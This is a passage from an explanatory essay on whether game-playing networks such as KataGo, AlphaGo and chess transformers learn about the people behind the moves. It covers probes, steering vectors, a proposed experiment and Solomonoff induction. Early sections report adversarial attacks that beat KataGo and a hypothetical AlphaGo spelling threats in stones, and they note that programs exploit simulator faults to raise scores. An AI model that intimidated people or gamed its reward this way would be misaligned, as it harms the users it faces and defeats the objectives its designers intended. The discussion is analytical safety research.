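The defences made attacks less reliable and increased the computing power they needed. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But none of the defences was secure. The last attacker from the nine rounds needed only 26 per cent of the computing power spent on its opponent, and the one trained separately needed less than 5 per cent.

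Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* for a network that combines the two designs. They trained it and a conventional network on a million human games, then began the test games from positions where the ring was already forming. The original attacker won 70 per cent of games against the conventional network and 24 per cent against the combined one. They did not train a new attacker, the method Tseng and colleagues used to break each of their own defences.

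Stopping a fixed attack was easy, so an attack keeps working only if the opponent does not adapt. This matters for System C because people adapt. Most amateurs can avoid the ring attack after hearing about it once.

### Why AlphaGo never spells out a threat

In an online discussion of AI safety, David Spies asked why AlphaGo never uses its stones to spell out a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning. Every move would be legal, and Spies supposed the strategy would work very well. He argued that AlphaGo would not try it even with unlimited computing power or a larger board with more room for letters. In his view, AlphaGo's model of the game does not include human psychology, or the fact that opponents care about staying alive as well as winning.

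The prediction calculation supports Spies on this point. The human games AlphaGo learned from presumably contained no messages written in stones, so knowing how people react to threats would not have helped it predict moves. Self-play would not have taught it this either, because its opponent was a copy of itself, which cannot read. AlphaGo may still have learned something about people, because estimating the players' strength could have improved its first network's predictions of moves in the human games.

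AlphaGo also had no incentive to make threats. Stones placed to form letters are mostly wasted, and a program that wasted stones would lose in self-play. Even if AlphaGo had known about fear in detail, its training would have favoured ordinary good moves. Spies mentions only the lack of knowledge, but the lack of incentive would have been enough to prevent threats.

A program can also exploit a weakness without understanding it. If training opponents resigned whenever the stones formed a certain shape, a program that made the shape by luck would learn to repeat it, without needing to know that the shape was a word or that words can frighten people. But the program is very unlikely to find the shape by luck, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 30 points on a Go board and part of a threat would earn no reward. The attackers that beat KataGo could practise against weaker versions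 of it, which gave them some early success to build on.

One reply to Spies was that AlphaGo would probably learn intimidation if it trained against very accurate simulations of people, especially if the simulated people never learned from experience. This is plausible, because the training would supply both the information and the incentive, and KataGo's attackers did learn to exploit an opponent that never changed. Spies himself suggested that Go might be easier for a program with an accurate model of its opponent's brain, because it could test a plan by running the model. But the designers would first have to build people's reactions to threats, including fear, into the simulation. Maia could not provide these reactions, because it has learned only from games in which people responded to ordinary moves.

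Another reply was that AI programs have often found ways to win that their designers did not intend, including by exploiting faults in the simulators that run their games. These cases show that training can reinforce any behaviour that raises the score. They are weaker evidence that a program would pursue something that had never raised its score. Spies argued that a system will try to affect the outside world only if its training rewarded such effects from the start. The cases of cheating are consistent with his view, because the cheats raised the score during training, but they do not prove it, since a trained system can behave in new ways when its situation changes.

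The same reply proposed an experiment in which the rules are changed so that a player who spells "I WIN" in stones wins immediately, to see which training methods discover this. The experiment would measure how well training finds hidden strategies. A program that found this one would have learned an extra rule of its game without learning anything about people.

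## Do systems trained on human games model the players?

Estimating how strong the players are can help a network predict human moves. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for such an estimate inside two networks that had never received a player's rating.

His networks are built like language models, but they are narrow systems because they were trained only on 16 million games from Lichess. Each game was a string of characters beginning, for example, "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the training objective was to predict the next character out of 32 possible ones. The networks started with random parameters and were given no rules, board diagrams or player ratings. The smaller one had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. After training, at least 99.6 per cent of their moves were legal.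 All 100 games in a sample differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not repeating games from memory.

### Reading strength from the activations

Lichess publishes the players' ratings with each game, so Karvonen could test whether the networks' activations varied with the ratings. He used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a given fact from a network's activations.

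He ran a trained network on a game and, between the 25th and 35th turns, recorded the 512 numbers, a, that one layer passed to the next. The probe consists of two lists of 512 weights, one for weak players and one for strong players. Multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding up the products gives a score for each group, and the two scores convert into a probability:

P(strong) = exp(w_strong·a) / (exp(w_strong·a) + exp(w_weak·a))

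Karvonen then adjusted the probes' weights until these probabilities best fitted White's actual rating, leaving the network unchanged. He trained the probes on 10,000 games that the network had not trained on, and tested them on 10,000 others. The probes only add up weighted activations, so they cannot analyse the chess on their own.

His first probe predicted White's rating as a number, with an average error of 150 points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 150 points above an opponent is expected to score 70 per cent. This was only a modest improvement on a probe of an untrained network, with random parameters, which had an average error of 215 points. Most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range was rarely far wrong.

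Karvonen therefore left out the players in the middle and used the probe only to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 88.6 per cent of the time on the 8-layer network and 90.5 per cent on the 16-layer one. On untrained networks it was right 70.2 and 69.3 per cent of the time, so training added about 20 percentage points. The untrained figures are presumably so high because even random calculations on a game record preserve some of its content. The test provides little information about the players in between, who account for most of the data.

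### Changing the estimate

A probe can find a pattern that the network never uses. To test for use, Karvonen made an *intervention*, a change to the activations while the network was running. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a skill vector, v, which he added to the activations x at several layers:

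x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the size of the change, and a negative α pushes towards weak play. Karvonen kept the changes small enough that more than 98 per cent of moves remained legal. The networks played 5,000 games in each condition against the engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, which he rates at roughly 1300. Games began from the normal starting position in half the conditions and after 20 random moves in the other half. The table gives win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

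| Network | Start | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After the random starts, the networks' win rates fell far below 50 per cent. If the random moves had only made the results more random, the rates would have moved towards 50 per cent. Karvonen argues that 20 random moves look like the work of very weak players, and that the most likely continuation of a weak game is more weak moves. In his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), he compares this to the early language model GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions with more nonsense. If he is right, the network could play better than it did, and adding the vector made it continue the game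 as stronger players would. The probe's results are consistent with this explanation, since it classed White as weak in 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random starts.

The networks had less to gain in games that began from the normal starting position. The players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen says is above the networks' own level, so the networks were already imitating stronger players.

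The fall to 11.9 per cent is weak evidence that the vector represents skill, because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse. An improvement is much harder to produce by accident. The larger network's 2.7-point gain from the normal start is small, and Karvonen reported the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate small gains. But the 26.5-point gain after random moves is far too large for luck or the choice of settings to explain. A vector built from the probe's weights did almost as well, at 42.2 per cent, so the pattern the probe found does affect the moves.

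The vector recovered only about half of the performance that the larger network lost through the random start. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* does not settle whether the rest stayed lost because the intervention was crude or because the network really is weaker in unfamiliar positions.

### A player or a run of bad moves?

Karvonen describes the networks as estimating the players' skill, but the same results could appear if the vector tracked only the quality of the moves. A network might detect that the last 20 moves were poor, and predict more poor moves, without representing anyone who made them. The probe put nearly all the games with random openings in the weak group, even though no player had chosen those opening moves.

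The difference between move quality and player strength matters because only move quality lies within the intended domain. The two are hard to separate, since a player's strength shows in a game record mainly through move quality. Like System A, the networks may need only a running count of White's good and bad moves.

Karvonen's probe does not show whether the network estimates each player's skill separately. The probe learned to predict only White's rating, and online opponents usually have similar ratings, so it might have done nearly as well from a single measure of how well both sides had played. Games between a strong player and a weak one could settle this. If the network predicted good moves for one side and blunders for the other, it would be tracking the players and not just the overall standard of play.

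The vector may also contain things unrelated to playing strength, because it reflects every average difference between the two sets of games by the 25th turn. These could include the choice of opening and the number of pieces left on the board. The safest reading is that the networks represent something correlated with playing strength and that it influences their moves, which is at most a very weak form of leakage.

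### Systems with the rating as an input

Most later predictors of human play are given the players' strength, so they do not have to infer it. Maia-2 replaces the first Maia's nine networks with one, which takes as input the position and both players' rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who describe these inputs in *Playing Dumb*, found that Maia-2 leaves some chess knowledge unused at its weaker settings.

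Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced its successor, Maia-3. Training gives Maia-3 one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and every other rating k is a mixture of the two:

e_k = γ·e_weak + (1 − γ)·e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

A rating of 1500, for instance, is a mix of 70 per cent weak and 30 per cent strong. On a test set of 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, the largest version of Maia-3 predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves people played, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 51.6 per cent for the first Maia.

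The KataGo project has released a Go network that imitates human players instead of playing its best. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as trained on human games from all ranks and periods. According to the release announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, the user can choose a rank to imitate, or a year of professional play as far back as 1800. The project suggests that developers could also use the network to estimate a player's rank, for example by running it at every rank setting and seeing which best predicts the player's moves.

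The skill representations in these systems are not evidence of leakage, because the designers wanted them and supplied the ratings as input. Carlson tested whether training on top of Maia-3 would produce a second representation of the ratings. He trained a list of 32 numbers for each player to improve Maia-3's predictions for that player. The lists explained only 12 per cent of the variation in club players' ratings, because Maia-3 already had the ratings and repeating them would have improved its predictions little. For players above 2500 the figure was 16 per cent. Carlson attributes the difference to Maia-3's rating input, which becomes unreliable above about 2600, so that rating information in the lists can still improve predictions.

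Maia-3 also makes it possible to see what a skill setting does inside a network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and left every parameter alone. The version he used has eight layers with 16 *attention heads* each. These are units that pass information between squares of the board. He removed the heads one at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for a given move changed. If m_l is the total change from removing the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation is

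c = Σ l·m_l / Σ m_l

He focused on forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. The depth rose at each of the 18 steps, although more than half of the knight's shift came between 700 and 1100. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at all ratings. Two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much at the top of the range as at the bottom, and at the top they accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect on knight forks. One of these two heads appears to follow the squares a knight can reach.

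As the rating rose, blunders became less likely, but the computation behind them also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, so the shift is not simply the network becoming surer of good moves. Litman notes that human players plan further ahead as they improve, but his results give little reason to equate layers with moves ahead, since puzzles with checkmate in three moves shifted no further than those with checkmate in one. The main results come from one size of Maia-3 and depend on rules he wrote to pick out each type of move. They concern how a supplied rating changes the network's chess calculations, so they are not evidence that it worked out anything about people.

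Unintended knowledge is better sought in what the rating leaves out. Monroe and colleagues suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses, so their earlier moves may help to predict later ones. They tested this by giving Maia-3 the preceding positions as well as the current one. Seven earlier positions improved its predictions substantially, but 31 brought no significant further gain. If the network were inferring more about the player as the game went on, the longer record should have helped. It seems more likely that the last few moves show what the player is currently doing, such as attacking on one side of the board.

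The closest thing to a motive in these findings is an unfinished attack, which the network may represent purely as a pattern of moves. None of the experiments on Karvonen's networks, Maia or KataGo tested for knowledge that players have bodies, speak languages, want to win or live in a world beyond the board. An estimate of a player's strength, together with the recent moves, is enough to explain the results without such knowledge.

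### How well self-play predicts people

Leela Chess Zero, which learns by self-play, provides a comparison. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) measured how often the move that Leela's network ranked first, without any search, was the move a person had played. The test sets included the benchmark from the first Maia paper of 2020, with 11.3 million Lichess positions, and 25,000 positions from over-the-board games from 2020–2024. The paper also tested three networks trained on human games, including Allie, which uses the whole sequence of moves so far.

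| Network | Training games | Lichess | Over the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Self-play | 43.1% | 47.7% |
| First Maia, nearest rating | Human | 51.2% | 48.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| Allie | Human | 57.2% | 55.7% |

Leela predicts 43 per cent of human moves, although its training included no human games. This is far better than chance, since a chess position usually offers at least 20 legal moves. People often choose good moves, and some positions leave only one sensible option, such as taking back a piece, so a network can predict a large share of human moves from chess skill alone. The other three networks, which were trained on human games, score 8 to 14 points higher than Leela on Lichess games, but part of that lead comes from extra inputs, such as the players' ratings and, in Allie's case, the earlier moves.

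The lead is about as large with the newest networks. Monroe and colleagues used the same basic design for Maia-3 and a recent Leela network, so the training games are the main difference between the two lines. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 per cent of the moves in one set of fast games, and Siu and Istead measured 41.3 per cent for Leela on the same set. The two papers' figures for Maia-2 on that set are within half a percentage point of each other, so the comparison is probably fair.

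Over the board, Leela came within 1 point of the first Maia, but Allie was still 8 points ahead, so human games still have something to add there. The first Maia may be poorly suited to these games, since it trained on online players rated between 1100 and 1900. Leela also matched a larger share of moves over the board than online, perhaps because people whose tournament games end up in a database are stronger than the average Lichess player and have longer to think, so they more often play the move Leela picks. Opening theory is a less likely explanation. The over-the-board set includes the first moves of each game, but Leela matched only 39 per cent of moves on another Lichess set that also included them.

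Carlson's experiments support this explanation. He compared two versions of a system that predicts the moves of leading Lichess players, one with the engine Leela's analysis of each position and one without. The analysis reduced the average log loss by 2.5 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 6.6 per cent for those above 3000. In the same comparison for Go, analysis by KataGo made almost no difference for strong amateurs, but it reduced the loss by 1.8 per cent for professionals in 2014–15 and 2.2 per cent for those in 2025. Most professionals in the earlier period could not have learned their moves from superhuman programs, so they and KataGo probably agree because both find good moves. A system can thus get better at predicting players as they get stronger, without any information about them.

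A self-play network also needs surprisingly little human data to predict people's moves well. Siu and Istead kept a Leela network fixed and attached a second branch, which they trained on about 67 million human moves, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. On the fast games, the combined system predicted 55.5 per cent of the moves, while Leela alone predicted 41.3 per cent. The combined system is not narrow, because the new branch takes written descriptions of the players, including their ratings, from a language model. But the fixed network learned its chess from self-play, and most of that knowledge evidently carried over. Leela lacked information about which moves people choose when they don't choose the best one.

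## What evidence would show that a system has learned about people?

Karvonen's chess networks contain a pattern that correlates with playing strength and affects their moves, but a running count of good and bad moves would do the same. A bolder claim, such as that a network has learned how tired people play, needs better evidence. Four tests, each harder than the one before, form a standard for such claims:

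| Test | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A probe can read the fact from the network's activations | The network has discarded every trace of the fact | The probe may have worked out the fact itself, or may be reading something that accompanies it |
| 2. The probe does better than suitable controls | The rival explanations that the controls cover | The network may not use the fact, and the controls may have missed a rival |
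| 3. Changing the representation changes behaviour as predicted | The representation is an idle by-product | It may be a narrow trick for predicting moves |
| 4. The same representation helps with a task outside the network's training | The representation is useful only for the original task | The system may never use it that way unless someone retrains it |

Karvonen's skill estimate passes the first test and does well on the third. It passes only part of the second because he used an untrained network as the control, which is a weak comparison. He did not try the fourth test.

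### When the probe does the learning

A network's activations usually preserve much of its input. A large enough probe could therefore recover the moves from the activations and estimate the player's strength by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. They then trained the same probes on a *control task*, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that reproduces them has presumably memorised them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

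| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling. Karvonen's probes were linear, so memorisation is less of a worry.

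In chess, a probe could memorise individual players. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict age from a network's activations on the games of 500 people. Openings and habits help to identify players, so the probe might learn to recognise each person and store their age. It would then do well on their other games even if the network represented nothing about age. The matching control task gives each player a random age, which the probe could predict only by memorising players. A simpler safeguard is to test the probe on people whose games it did not train on, because it cannot have memorised their ages.

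Control tasks can also mislead. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task, best solved by pure memorisation. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74 per cent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a network contains no information that helps predict the random labels. A chess network that represents individual style would contain such information, so a high score on random ages would not prove that the probe was at fault.

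Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the network's activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block, then repeat the process until the receiver has every label. The total length in bits is

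L = t₁·log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the true labels in the next one. If the activations contain a clear pattern, the probe finds it early and the message is short. In the ELMo task, a large probe reached 97.5 per cent on real labels and 91.9 per cent on random ones, but the messages took 96 and 515 kilobits. Without a probe, either would have taken about 5,100.

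### Facts that accompany move quality

A control with random labels cannot distinguish between two correlated properties. A probe for player strength could be highly selective even if the network represented only the quality of the moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the probed property. That conclusion is too strong when another property predicts the same labels, as move quality does here. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes earlier methods that estimate a player's strength from how far their moves depart from the best ones, and others that predict a rating from the moves of a single game. Tired or hurried people presumably also make more mistakes, so a fatigue probe might detect only the mistakes.

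Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to separate such facts. They train one probe on a baseline, B, and another on the baseline together with the activations, a. The gain is

G = H(Y|B) − H(Y|B,a)

where Y is the fact and each H is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains after the probe's forecast. For fatigue, B would list whatever is easy to compute from the moves, such as the average error, the number of blunders, the opening and the number of pieces left. Suppose that B alone leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether a player is in the first or fourth hour of a session, and that adding the activations reduces this to 0.93 (the figures are invented). The network then contributes 0.02 bits beyond the move statistics.

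The baseline has to be strong, because G also rises when a network makes information already in the baseline easier to read. If B lists the error on every move, a linear probe cannot compute how much the errors vary. A network that computes this variation would show a gain, even though the variation is a move statistic. The baseline should therefore include the forecast of the best predictor that researchers can train on move statistics alone.

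Researchers can also check a probe by shuffling labels within matched groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this check to probes that predict which internal states from a language model's chain of reasoning will recover an answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only a state's place in the chain. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same place, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it. For chess, researchers could group games by error rate, opening and length, then shuffle the fatigue labels within each group. If a probe trained on the real labels did better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it would have to be using information other than those three features.

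### Knowledge that does not show

A probe can miss information that a network's activations contain. Karvonen recounts that Li and colleagues trained a network on games of Othello, a board game, and could read the board from its activations only with non-linear probes. Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear probes, and found that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. These methods still worked poorly on a network trained on about 133,000 human Othello games. Karvonen suspected a shortage of data, trained a network on 120 times as many chess games, and could read the contents of each square with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy.

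A network can also contain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show. Jiao and colleagues studied this in Maia-2, which predicts human moves at a chosen rating. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Setting a low rating might remove relevant chess knowledge from the activations, or leave it there and change how the network uses it.

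To find out, they defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as a knight fork, a pinned rook or an underdefended piece on a particular square. They trained linear probes for each concept at all 11 skill settings, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Average accuracy was about 96 per cent at every setting. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93 per cent when tested at the lowest.

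Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's output layer, training a separate version for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent on positions held back for testing. Layers trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers amplified internal features associated with each concept without retraining any layer. This raised the share to 42.7 per cent, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent.

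The contrast between 14.4 and 82.8 per cent probably exaggerates how much general chess skill was hidden. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers chose positions in which the lowest setting always blunders. The new output layers also had an easier task than ordinary play, because each was trained and tested on positions where the best move dealt with one known concept. Of the 172 concepts, 128 concern a piece on one particular square, so a layer for an underdefended piece on e5 could score well by favouring captures on e5. This would also explain why most layers did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts.

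The steady probe accuracy is not very surprising either, because the layers that first process the board never receive the rating. Jiao and colleagues also do not report how well the probes would do on an untrained network. But the retrained layers could only reweight existing activations, so those activations must already have contained much of the information needed to choose the better moves.

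All 172 concepts are about chess, and the study did not test for knowledge of people, but it is relevant to how to look for such knowledge. An investigator should freeze a program's network and try to train a new output layer that uses an estimate of the opponent's strength before concluding from the program's play that it has no such estimate.

### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal. It compares three families of networks, with the same design and amount of training and with sizes from about 5 million to 250 million parameters:

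- The *human family* predicts moves in games between people. Its input includes earlier moves but no names, ratings, clocks or dates.
- The *engine family* predicts moves in games between chess engines, which the researchers weaken to match the people in strength, frequency of errors and size of errors. Each engine account also makes more errors when short of time and late in a session, by the same amounts as people do.
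- The *self-play family* learns from the rules alone.

The researchers then run every network on the same human games and train probes for five facts. The baseline for each probe includes its most likely rivals:

| Fact | Label for the probe | Rivals in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Rating | Errors so far |
| Identity | Account | Rating, favourite openings |
| Time pressure | Share of the clock remaining | Errors, stage of the game |
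| Fatigue | Games already played in the session | Errors, recent losses |
| Era | Year of the game | Fashionable openings |

To test for fatigue, researchers should compare the same person's games from early and late in a session, because people who play long sessions may differ from those who don't. To test for identity, they could follow Carlson, who fitted his player vectors on top of a network that already received the rating. Era would be easier to study in Go, where researchers could train a copy of KataGo's human-style network without its year input and check whether it infers the year.

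The main measurement is how much more the human family adds to the baseline than the engine family does:

Δ = G_human − G_engine

The engine family is trained on players whose error rates change, but not on people. If time pressure affects human play only by adding errors, it should be equally readable from the engine and human families, and Δ should be close to zero. The self-play family shows how much can be read from a network through chess skill alone. A positive Δ could also arise because human games are unfamiliar to the engine family. Jiao and colleagues' chess concepts could be used to check for this. If those concepts are less readable from the engine family than from the human family in human games, the comparison is unfair.

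The input data limits what a system can learn about people. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) found that giving a move predictor the last 20 moves as well as the current position raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and that adding clock information raised it by another 2.38. The paper suggests that the earlier moves reveal habits and momentum, but, as with Maia-3, they may only show the player's current plan. Either way, a network that receives one position at a time has little chance of detecting fatigue.

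The training games must also include positions in which players are short of time. Tang and colleagues left out positions in which either player had less than 30 seconds, so their data would be useless for this purpose. Games between the highest-rated players also need to be checked for moves chosen by chess engines. Carlson found that automated accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules supplied between 76 and 98 per cent of the unfiltered positions from players rated above 3000, but almost none at club level.

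The nearest published experiment on time pressure comes from Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two networks based on Maia-3's design. One received the players' clocks and recent thinking times, while the other did not. On 183,426 positions from real time trouble, they compared the blunder rates of people and networks:

| Player | Blunders |
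|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Same network, told there was plenty of time | 9.0% |
| Network without clock information | 9.5% |

The boards were identical in all four cases, so the change from 11.4 to 9.0 per cent came from the time inputs alone. The third test requires this kind of specific prediction. But Dziwniel and Lu changed an input they had deliberately supplied, not an internal representation the network had formed unprompted, so the result is not evidence of leakage. The result also rests on a single training run for each network.

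Their network without a clock is more directly relevant to leakage. They trained it to predict how long people think, and its input included the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Its average prediction fell from 5.2 seconds when players had plenty of time to 3.1 seconds in the worst time trouble, while people's actual average fell from 4.5 to 1.2 seconds. The positions therefore contain some information about time pressure. This may be only because time trouble tends to come late in a game, which is why the proposed baseline includes the stage of the game.

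For the interventions, the researchers would build a vector for each fact, as Karvonen did for skill, and add it to the activations. Random vectors of the same length would serve as controls. For the fourth test, they would freeze each network and train a new output layer to predict thinking time and resignations, neither of which was part of its original training. The two hypotheses then predict:

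| Test | Only move statistics | A model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Strength probe | Works in the human and engine families | Works in the human and engine families |
| Probes for the other four facts, beyond the baseline | No gain, or the same gain in both families | A larger gain in the human family, including for new players |
| Adding the time-pressure vector | More errors of every kind, as if the player were weaker | More errors in the positions where hurried people make them |
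| Predicting thinking time and resignations | No better than a predictor using move statistics | Better, and the forecasts change when the fatigue vector is added |
| Increasing network size | Still no gain beyond the baseline | A gain at one or more sizes |

The strength probe cannot decide between the hypotheses, but it checks that the method works. If it fails, the other probes' failures mean little.

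The "only move statistics" hypothesis would be refuted if the human family showed a clear gain on new players, the engine family did not, and the fatigue vector changed forecasts of thinking time and resignation in the direction seen in real games. A successful probe alone would not refute it, since the baseline might have omitted a relevant statistic.

Refuting the "model of people" hypothesis takes more care, because the probes might be too weak to find such a model. The researchers could test the probes' sensitivity by planting an artificial habit in the engine games. For example, some engine accounts could prefer knight moves late in a session whenever two moves are equally good, which would leave their error rate unchanged. The researchers could set the strength of the habit so that knowing about it improved move prediction as much as knowing a person's session length does. If the probes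 found the planted habit in the engine family but no sign of fatigue in the human family at any size, the human family's networks would almost certainly contain no usable model of fatigue. If the probes also missed the planted habit, the result would be inconclusive.

A network could learn some facts about people and not others. In Dziwniel and Lu's experiment, time information improved move prediction by 0.73 percentage points overall, but by 2.45 points when players had less than 5 per cent of their time left. Fatigue probably affects moves less than being that short of time does, so training would be less likely to make a network represent it.

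## Could a far more capable system infer the outside world from a board game?

The traces that fatigue or temperament leave in a game may be too faint for today's networks to detect. A far more capable system might still find them in the same records and work out what sort of beings made the moves. The best-known argument that a little data can reveal a great deal is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI.

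### A message in the stars

In the story, stars brighten or dim, timed so that people on Earth see one change every second. They record the changes as bits and soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, and that the sequence nearly repeats every 512 groups, as neighbouring rows of a picture do. The signal stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. After years of analysis, they have two main theories. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, an array of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits fit the projection theory but not the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

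Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps behind Newton's theory. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that repeated data add nothing, and that a reasoner cannot learn about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it. But he thinks people fall far short of these limits.

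Game records contain a lot of data. As a rough guess, recording each human move takes about 2 bits even with a good predictor. At that rate, Karvonen's 16 million training games of 65 half-moves each would compress to about 2 billion bits, roughly 500 times the length of the first grid.

However, the senders in the story transmit pictures of their own world, whereas a chess record contains no picture of the players. Even with these pictures, some of which show creatures using tentacles to move objects and make signs, the people on Earth begin to work out the senders' psychology only after thousands of years.

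### Weighing every explanation

The limits Yudkowsky has in mind come from *Solomonoff induction*, a precise theory of ideal reasoning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the theory's ideas to three older thinkers. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, William of Ockham preferred the simplest, and Thomas Bayes began the mathematics of revising beliefs as evidence arrives.

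In Solomonoff's theory, the data are a string of zeros and ones, and an explanation is any computer program that prints such a string. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of writing it by flipping a coin ℓ times. The reasoner discards every program whose output contradicts the data and lets the others vote on the next bit. If b is the data so far, the total weight of the surviving programs is

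M(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers each program p whose output begins with b, leaving out longer copies that only add unused instructions. The chance that the next bit is 1 is the weight of the programs that print b followed by 1, divided by M(b).

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. A two-line program can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones is longer because it needs a counter. If the programs are 100 and 150 bits long (invented figures), the shorter one starts with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the weight of the longer one, so the reasoner strongly expects another zero. If a one appears instead, the reasoner discards the shorter program and the longer one gains weight.

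No theory can predict every human move with certainty, so a theory of chess games has to give probabilities. Each move then multiplies the theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave it. With the same −log₂ penalty as for System A, the weight after n moves is

2^(−(program length + total penalty))

A longer theory can overtake a shorter one if its better predictions save more bits than its extra length costs.

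If some program generates the data exactly, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1.4 wrong predictions for each bit of that program's length, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a program of 1,000 bits, that is at most about 1,400 mistakes, however long the data go on. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) gives a similar limit for random data, where the limit on total squared error depends only on the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities.

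The guarantee applies to predictions. If two programs predict every game equally well, no number of games will help the reasoner choose between them, even if only one of the programs contains people.

### How many games would a theory of people need?

Suppose one theory of the games covers the rules, the players' skill and their styles. A second theory adds people: beings who get tired, grow impatient and learn from books. The second is K bits longer, but saves an average of d bits per move. After n moves, its weight relative to the first is

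2^(dn − K)

so it breaks even after K/d moves.

Nobody has measured K or d, so any figures are illustrative. If K is 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, and d is 0.01 bits, the theory with people breaks even after 10 billion moves. That is about ten times as many as 16 million games contain. After those 16 million games, the theory with people has saved only 10.4 million bits, and its weight is still negligible. The answer depends heavily on d:

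| Saving per move | Moves to break even | Games of 65 half-moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1 billion | 15 million |
| 0.01 bits | 10 billion | 154 million |
| 0.001 bits | 100 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 0.0001 bits | 1 trillion | 15 billion |

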